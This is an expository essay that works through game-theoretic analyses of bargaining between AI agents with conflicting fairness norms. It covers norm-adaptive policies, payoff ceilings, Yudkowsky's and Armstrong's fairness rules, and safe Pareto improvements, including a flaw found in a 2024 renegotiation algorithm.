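An agent that will follow either norm ends up with whichever one its counterpart insists on. The March draft illustrates this with a protocol in which each developer trains a separate amTFT policy for every welfare function it is willing to use, and the agents announce their sets of functions before playing. If the sets overlap, the protocol picks a function at random from the overlap and both agents follow it. If the sets don't overlap, each agent uses a default policy, which is utilitarian for player 1 and inequity-averse for player 2.

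Stastny and colleagues give these payoffs for the asymmetric game:

| Player 1 announces | Player 2 announces utilitarian | Player 2 announces inequity-averse | Player 2 announces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Inequity-averse | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Both | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

If both agents announce both functions, they avoid failure and get (3, 1.5) on average. But this isn't an equilibrium, because player 1 could get 4 instead of 3 by announcing only the utilitarian function, and player 2 could get 2 instead of 1.5 by announcing only the inequity-averse function.

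The draft contrasts this with Pure Coordination, where the agents announce which actions they would accept. An agent that accepts both actions gets 1 whatever the other player announces, while an agent that accepts only one risks getting 0. Flexibility has no downside here because neither player cares which action they match on. In a bargaining problem, the same flexibility gives the counterpart a reason to be stubborn.

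### A game of Chicken

Neither player has a reason to announce only its counterpart's favourite, since announcing both is never worse and sometimes better. Without those announcements, each player has two options:

| | Player 2 insists on S | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on B | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Player 1 accepts either | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

This is a game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but the worst outcome is if neither does. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk) uses the same comparison for AI systems with incompatible commitments, and describes the announcement protocol as only a partial solution. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) also gives Chicken as an example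 of a mixed-motive coordination problem.

The game has two equilibria in which one player insists and the other yields. Their payoffs are (4,1) and (2,2), the two outcomes the players were originally arguing about. In a third equilibrium both players randomise, which is a natural guide to what might happen if nothing determines who should yield. The draft doesn't calculate this third equilibrium, but the calculation is short.

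If player 2 insists with probability q, player 1 gets 4(1 − q) by insisting and 2q + 3(1 − q) by accepting either norm. These are equal when q is 1/3. If player 1 insists with probability p, player 2 gets 2(1 − p) by insisting and p + 1.5(1 − p) by accepting either norm. These are equal when p is 1/3. Both players therefore insist one time in three, and talks fail one time in nine. Average payoffs are about (2.67, 1.33), compared with (3, 1.5) if both were always flexible.

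The protocol still does much better than choosing B or S without talking. In the corresponding equilibrium of the original game, player 1 chooses B two thirds of the time and player 2 chooses S two thirds of the time. They fail to match five times in nine, and their average payoffs are about (1.33, 0.67), half of what they get with the protocol.

The protocol fails more often when the players care more about which deal they get. If the two deals were worth (9,1) and (1,9) to the players, then by the same calculation each player would insist 80% of the time, and talks would fail 64% of the time.

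#### Disagreeing about how to settle disagreements

Choosing how flexible to be is therefore a bargaining problem too. Two principals could try to solve it by agreeing on a rule for what their agents should do when their norms conflict. Stastny and colleagues call such a rule a higher-order norm, a norm whose compliant policies are themselves norm-adaptive. Examples include "if we disagree, draw again with equal probabilities" and "if we disagree, take turns". But agents could hold different higher-order norms, just as they can hold different welfare functions.

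One such dispute, noted in the draft, is over how often the protocol should pick each function in the overlap. It picks evenly, but player 1 would rather it picked the utilitarian function more often, and player 2 would rather it didn't. An even draw can also be wasteful. Suppose the asymmetric game had a third deal worth (3.1, 1.8). The utilitarian function would select (4, 1) and the egalitarian function (2, 2), but a coin toss between them averages (3, 1.5), which is worse for both players than the third deal.

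Economists have studied a similar problem called meta-bargaining, in which each player backs a formula for dividing the gains and a mechanism turns the two formulas into an outcome. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that a mechanism proposed by Eric van Damme in 1986 can produce outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal, and modified it. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* presents a different mechanism under which the egalitarian solution is the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every game. That would settle which formula to use for players who had already accepted the mechanism, but a utilitarian principal would have reason to reject the mechanism itself.

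### When flexibility leaves an agent worse off

Stastny and colleagues say that if one player switches from amTFT(w) to amTFT(W), where w is in the set W, the result is a weak Pareto improvement, meaning that nobody loses and somebody may gain. In the announcement table, whether this holds depends on the other player. If player 2 insists on S, player 1's switch to being flexible changes the outcome from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and both gain. If player 2 is already flexible, the same switch changes the outcome from (4, 1) to (3, 1.5), and player 1 loses. Player 1 can also lose without announcements, since two flexible amTFT(W) agents that redraw evenly also average (3, 1.5) once they settle.

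The Coin Game results seem to contain another exception. Two utilitarian players score 0.82, but the score falls to 0.69 when player 2 adds the inequity-averse function to its set. The agents already agreed, and flexibility probably created a conflict by leading player 2 to try a norm that its partner didn't accept. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the drop could be chance.

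A principal's incentive to build a flexible agent therefore depends on how stubborn it expects the other player to be. In the Chicken game, player 1 does better by accepting either norm only if it thinks player 2 will insist more than a third of the time, and the same threshold applies to player 2. The paper argues that fear of failure will push principals towards flexibility. This is right when they expect stubborn counterparts, but principals who expect accommodating ones have a reason to build stubborn agents.

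Agents can also be partly flexible by giving more weight to the norm they prefer. Suppose player 1 draws the utilitarian function 90% of the time and player 2 draws evenly, and both redraw after each mismatch. They still waste one round on average, but they settle on B nine times in ten, and player 1's average payoff after settling is 3.8. If player 2 responds by drawing its preferred norm 90% of the time, they are again equally likely to settle on either norm, but they waste between four and five rounds on average first.

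### A ceiling for agents that do not give way

An appendix to the paper gives a more general argument that no design can avoid this trade-off. Let πʷ be a policy pair that maximises player 1's preferred welfare function, w, and let πʷ′ be a policy pair that maximises player 2's, w′. Both pairs are equilibria. In cross-play, player 1 uses its half of πʷ and player 2 uses its half of πʷ′.

Player 1 then faces a policy from the equilibrium πʷ′. By the definition of an equilibrium, player 1 can't do better against that policy than by playing its own half of πʷ′, so its payoff is at most V₁(πʷ′). By the same reasoning, player 2's payoff is at most V₂(πʷ). In the asymmetric game, player 1 therefore gets at most 2 per round, its payoff from (2,2), and player 2 gets at most 1, its payoff from (4,1).

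Even to reach this ceiling, the agents would have to waste a third of the rounds, for example by matching on B in a third of them, matching on S in another third, and failing to match in the rest. They can beat the ceiling only if at least one of them uses a policy outside such an equilibrium. Suppose player 2's agent normally plays S but gives in when player 1 insists on B, so that player 1 averages more than 2. Then a player 1 that had accepted S would do better by insisting on B, and "both play S" would no longer be an equilibrium. Letting the agents communicate doesn't remove this limit.

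The paper states the bound more broadly, as the smaller of the player's payoffs in the two equilibria:

Vᵢ(π₁ʷ, π₂ʷ′) ≤ min{Vᵢ(πʷ), Vᵢ(πʷ′)}

This follows when each player insists on the norm it prefers, but it can fail when each insists on the norm that favours the other. Suppose player 1's agent is egalitarian and plays S, but switches permanently to B if player 2 ever plays B. Player 2's agent is utilitarian and always plays B. Each policy is half of an equilibrium that maximises that agent's welfare function. The agents fail to match in the first round, then get (4,1) in every later round. Player 1 averages nearly 4, although the printed formula limits it to 2. An agent can therefore safely give way when the other agent's norm gives it a higher payoff.

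The ceiling is the most that unyielding agents can get, and they may do much worse. The appendix proves this for repeated games that meet a few technical conditions. Some policies maximise their welfare function when both players follow the same norm, but respond to any deviation by holding the other player's payoff down forever. If two such policies with different norms meet, each treats the other's behaviour as a deviation. From some round onwards, neither player gets more than it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff.

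This result shows that such policies exist, but not that training tends to produce them. In the asymmetric game, though, these policies look ordinary, because each player punishes the other with the action its own norm recommends. Player 1 limits player 2's payoff most by playing B, and player 2 limits player 1's most by playing S, so the punishment looks exactly like the original deadlock and both players get 0.

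## How the problem was taken up, and other ways to handle it

The clearest later uses of the 2021 paper come from people close to it, and they draw on its account of the problem more than its proposed solution. The post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) cites it for the claim that even extremely capable agents may make incompatible demands, because they can start from different beliefs or reason differently when computing power is limited. Jesse Clifton also co-wrote the 2021 paper. The technical paper that the post summarises doesn't cite the 2021 paper, and neither the post nor the technical paper builds on norm-adaptive policies.

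*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey that Clifton also co-wrote, cites the paper three times. One citation supports a suggestion that researchers study whether norms that emerge in different populations of agents are compatible. The survey illustrates the danger with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. The first yields to an ambulance by moving right, and the second by moving left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

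This is Pure Coordination, so a shared rule would fix it. A bargaining problem is harder to settle that way.

### Agreeing on a norm before deployment

The most direct remedy is for developers to agree on a norm before their agents interact. In the asymmetric game, they could have both agents alternate between B and S, which would give average payoffs of (3, 1.5).

Choosing the norm is itself a bargaining problem, since player 1's developer would rather agree on the utilitarian function. This doesn't necessarily prevent agreement, because people can negotiate for months and offer concessions on other issues, which the agents in the 2021 experiments couldn't do.

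The more serious objection is that a norm gets harder to specify as systems grow more complex. In the asymmetric game, "alternate between B and S" is a complete instruction. A norm for commercial negotiations would have to specify how to compare the two sides' gains, what happens if talks fail, which departures deserve punishment, and what to do in situations nobody foresaw. Developers would then have to check that two differently built systems had learned the same thing from it. Even in the 2021 experiments, some agents trained on the utilitarian function settled on the egalitarian outcome. Hammond and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for agents that coordinate in words, which must connect those words to actions in the same way even if they use different tools.

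Who takes part also matters. Ten developers negotiating in pairs would need 45 agreements, while a common standard would have to satisfy all ten. Hammond and colleagues doubt that remedies based on changing agents' objectives will work if self-interested companies develop the agents independently.

A partial agreement could still help. For example, if developers agreed only on measuring gains in money, two utilitarian agents could no longer clash over units. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) mentions another possibility, writing strong norms of impartiality into a public document that describes how a model should behave. But impartial agents can still disagree, as the asymmetric game shows.

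### Accepting an unfair deal at a price

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a rule for agents that have failed to agree on what is fair. Under this rule, an agent accepts a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the agent considers fair.

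The post's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts four rounds. Constant cooperation gives each agent 12, and constant defection gives each 8. If the other agent offers (9, 14), with 9 for you, you should refuse, because an agent known to accept such offers will receive nothing better. But suppose the other agent sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. You can safely accept (10, 11), since the other agent gets 11 instead of the 12 you would gladly have given it. The other agent can accept for the same reason, because you get 10 instead of the 11 it considers fair. Neither agent gains from its view of fairness, and both get more than 8.

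In the asymmetric game, suppose player 1 thinks (4,1) is fair and player 2 thinks (2,2) is. Player 1 can accept deals that give player 2 less than 1, and player 2 can accept deals that give player 1 less than 2. How much less depends on the penalty each player chooses. If each lowers the other's limit by 0.1 for every unit of its own payoff it gives up, the best deal they can both accept is about (1.88, 0.79). They could reach it by deliberately failing to match in some rounds.

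In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed dropping the penalty, so that each player gets what the other considers its fair share. Player 2 thinks player 1 should get 2, and player 1 thinks player 2 should get 1, so the result is (2,1), which is better for both than (1.88, 0.79). Neither can gain by exaggerating, because a player's view of fairness affects only the other player's payoff.

Other commenters objected that if my view of fairness doesn't affect my own payoff, I have no reason to be generous, and an agent with even a slight taste for harming others would assign them as little as possible. I could also threaten, at no loss to myself, to lower your share unless you raised mine. Someone replied that every procedure is open to such threats. Yudkowsky's penalty lowers the payoffs of agents who act out of ill will, but it also lowers those of honest agents whenever they disagree.

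Both versions are very inefficient, since at (2,1) each player gets two thirds of what it would get by alternating between B and S. Both also assume that each agent already has a definition of a fair deal, which Yudkowsky calls "magical". But they handle the unusual case in which each agent insists on the norm that favours its counterpart well. If player 1 thinks (2,2) is fair and player 2 thinks (4,1) is fair, neither objects to getting more, so any mixture of B and S is acceptable to both. Armstrong's formula can't be used to choose one, because it would give the players (4,2), which isn't a possible outcome of the game.

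### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* takes a different approach, which leaves the agents' demands alone and makes failure less harmful. It considers players who send representatives to play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Suppose two countries would go to war over a territory if talks failed. They could agree to hold a lottery instead, in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both could then bargain as hard as before without having to fight.

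DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to agents that can read each other's code. Each player submits a program that chooses an action after examining the other player's program. A renegotiation program works roughly as follows:

1. Work out what would happen if both players used their default programs, the ones they would have submitted without renegotiation.
2. If some other outcome would be better for one player and no worse for the other, name a set of such outcomes that would be acceptable. This set can depend on how the other program chooses its own set.
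3. If the two sets overlap, use an agreed selection rule to pick an outcome from the overlap. If they don't, play the defaults.

In one of the paper's examples, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The payoffs are (3,1) for the first slot, (1,3) for the second, (1,1) for the third, and (0,0) if they fail to agree. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, they don't schedule a meeting. With renegotiation, they can fall back on the third slot.

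#### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player will choose a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. They call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the asymmetric game, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are (4,1), (2,2) and the mixtures between them. Player 1 gets at least 2 in all of these and player 2 gets at least 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (2,1).

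Suppose player 1's default is B and player 2's is S, which gives (0,0). Player 1 adds to its set every outcome in which player 2 gets exactly 1 and player 1 gets between 2 and 4. Player 2 adds every outcome in which player 1 gets exactly 2 and player 2 gets between 1 and 2. The only outcome in both sets is (2,1), so the agents reach that one.

Player 1's offer is supposed to be safe because it never gives player 2 more than 1, which is what player 2 would get by giving in completely. A more generous offer might not be safe, because if player 1 also offered (3, 1.5), a player 2 that would have settled for (4, 1) would have a reason to take (4, 1) off its own list.

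The result depends on several assumptions:

- The players commit independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first.
- Each can verify the other's program and knows the payoffs of every outcome.
- The players can randomise jointly, which they need to do to reach a point like (2,1).
- A player that expects to do equally well with a larger or a smaller set of acceptable outcomes chooses the larger one.
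- If adding outcomes to the overlap makes an improvement for everyone possible, the selection rule doesn't leave anyone worse off.
- Players believe that others won't punish them for renegotiating or for offering the floor.

The authors argue that agreeing on a selection rule isn't another bargaining problem, because a player who dislikes the rule can get the same result by changing which outcomes it accepts.

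Even if all these assumptions hold, the theory guarantees little more than the floor. Suppose the agents renegotiate over many rounds, and each believes the other will probably concede almost everything in the last round. Each then offers only tiny improvements in the earlier rounds, and they finish just above (2,1). Such beliefs are consistent with the assumptions, though they may be unwise.

### Why (2,1) keeps coming up

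Armstrong's variant and the 2024 floor both give (2,1). This is also the 2021 paper's ceiling for two agents that each insist on their preferred norm. Macé and colleagues note that their floor is related to the 2013 proposals. Neither technical paper compares the floor with the 2021 ceiling, but the comparison follows from their definitions.

In all three cases, each player gets what it would get at the other's favourite outcome. For the ceiling, this follows from the equilibrium argument in the previous section. In Armstrong's variant, this is the rule itself. For the floor, it holds because player 2's favourite happens to be the Pareto-optimal outcome that is worst for player 1, and vice versa.

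The three are no longer all the same when the norms are less extreme. Suppose player 1 is still utilitarian but player 2 follows the Nash function and wants (3, 1.5). The ceiling and Armstrong's variant both become (3, 1), while the floor stays at (2, 1) because it depends only on the game.

All three avoid rewarding stubbornness. An agent has no reason to hold out if doing so never earns it more than giving in would have. Renegotiation would let agents as stubborn as the 2021 agents reach (2,1) instead of (0,0), although flexible agents could do better still.

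### The flaw in the algorithm

Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the 2024 paper, found a problem with the assumption that nobody will punish an agent for offering the floor. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni explains that the algorithm makes its offer to any agent that uses the same general kind of renegotiation program, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder.

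The asymmetric game makes this concrete. If the players in the previous section's game of Chicken know that failure will now give them (2,1) instead of (0,0), the payoffs become:

| | Player 2 insists on S | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on B | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Player 1 accepts either | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

If player 1 insists, player 2 gets 1 whatever it does. If player 1 is flexible, player 2 gets 2 by insisting and only 1.5 by being flexible. So player 2 never loses by insisting, and neither does player 1. If both insist, they get (2, 1), which is less than the (2.67, 1.33) they would average in the randomised equilibrium without the safety net. The safety net rules out the worst outcome, but it also removes the players' reason to be flexible, which was to avoid that outcome. This doesn't contradict the definition of a safe Pareto improvement, which compares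 outcomes for a given pair of original strategies. But the players may choose different strategies once they know the safety net is there.

The authors accept that their argument is questionable as it stands. They propose that player 1 offer (2,1) only if player 2 doesn't bargain harder because of the offer. A player 2 that bargained harder to exploit the floor would then lose it. DiGiovanni writes that the algorithm "should be reworked" and that the repair looks straightforward but still needs formal confirmation.

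A conditional offer also requires more of the agents, because player 1 has to know what player 2 would have done without the offer. The agenda discusses two tests for this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known about the refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that its counterpart would refuse, passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers haven't settled which test is necessary.

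Even with a conditional offer, an agent that refuses to renegotiate might bargain harder against any agent known to use safe Pareto improvements, without looking closely at that agent's program. The agenda lists this as a separate open problem.

### Methods that need no agreement on fairness

The 2021 paper argued for agents that recognise one another's norms and adopt them when necessary. By 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk was putting much of its effort into methods that let agents keep their norms. DiGiovanni favours safe Pareto improvements for two reasons. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and the main examples don't require any party to change its demands. The second reason concerns the main weakness of norm-adaptive policies.

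One of these examples is a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor a new goal that the agent doesn't otherwise care about, and the successor responds to threats against that goal just as it would to threats against the original one. A counterpart can then threaten the new goal instead, and carrying out that threat does less real damage. This approach might not require agents to predict how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, because a counterpart could check that the goal had changed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study another approach in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026), using promises whose violation others can detect afterwards.

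The centre worries most that agents or their developers will accidentally rule out such methods. For instance, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but this would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when no human could be reached. The agenda includes planned tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would cause this kind of problem. DiGiovanni reports that the models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material.

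*A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops several assumptions of the 2024 result. Agents no longer commit at the same time. Before bargaining starts, each can bind itself in stages, improve its ability to make commitments, or refuse to learn what the other has committed to. An agent might refuse to learn this to show that an early, aggressive commitment would not influence it, but its counterpart could do the same. They can then lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of the same resource. The model doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium or share a bargaining solution. This is close to the starting point of the 2021 paper, but here the conflict comes from strategic commitments as well as from training.

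Agents may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements. In the territorial dispute, one country might accept only a lottery based on each side's chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only a fifty-fifty lottery. If neither gives way, they fight. The 2024 result was meant to limit this danger by giving both sides a minimum outcome they could reach even if they couldn't agree on a better one, so the flaw in its algorithm matters.

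Even with a working floor, the players would still disagree about which outcome to choose. In the asymmetric game, the floor is (2,1), and every mixture of (4,1) and (2,2) is at least as good for both players. They could treat the floor as the new result of failure and measure gains from there, as in a 2022 bargaining solution that DiGiovanni and colleagues mention. The egalitarian choice then moves from (2,2) to about (2.67, 1.67), where each player gains about 0.67. But the utilitarian choice is still (4,1), because changing the starting point doesn't change which outcome has the largest sum.
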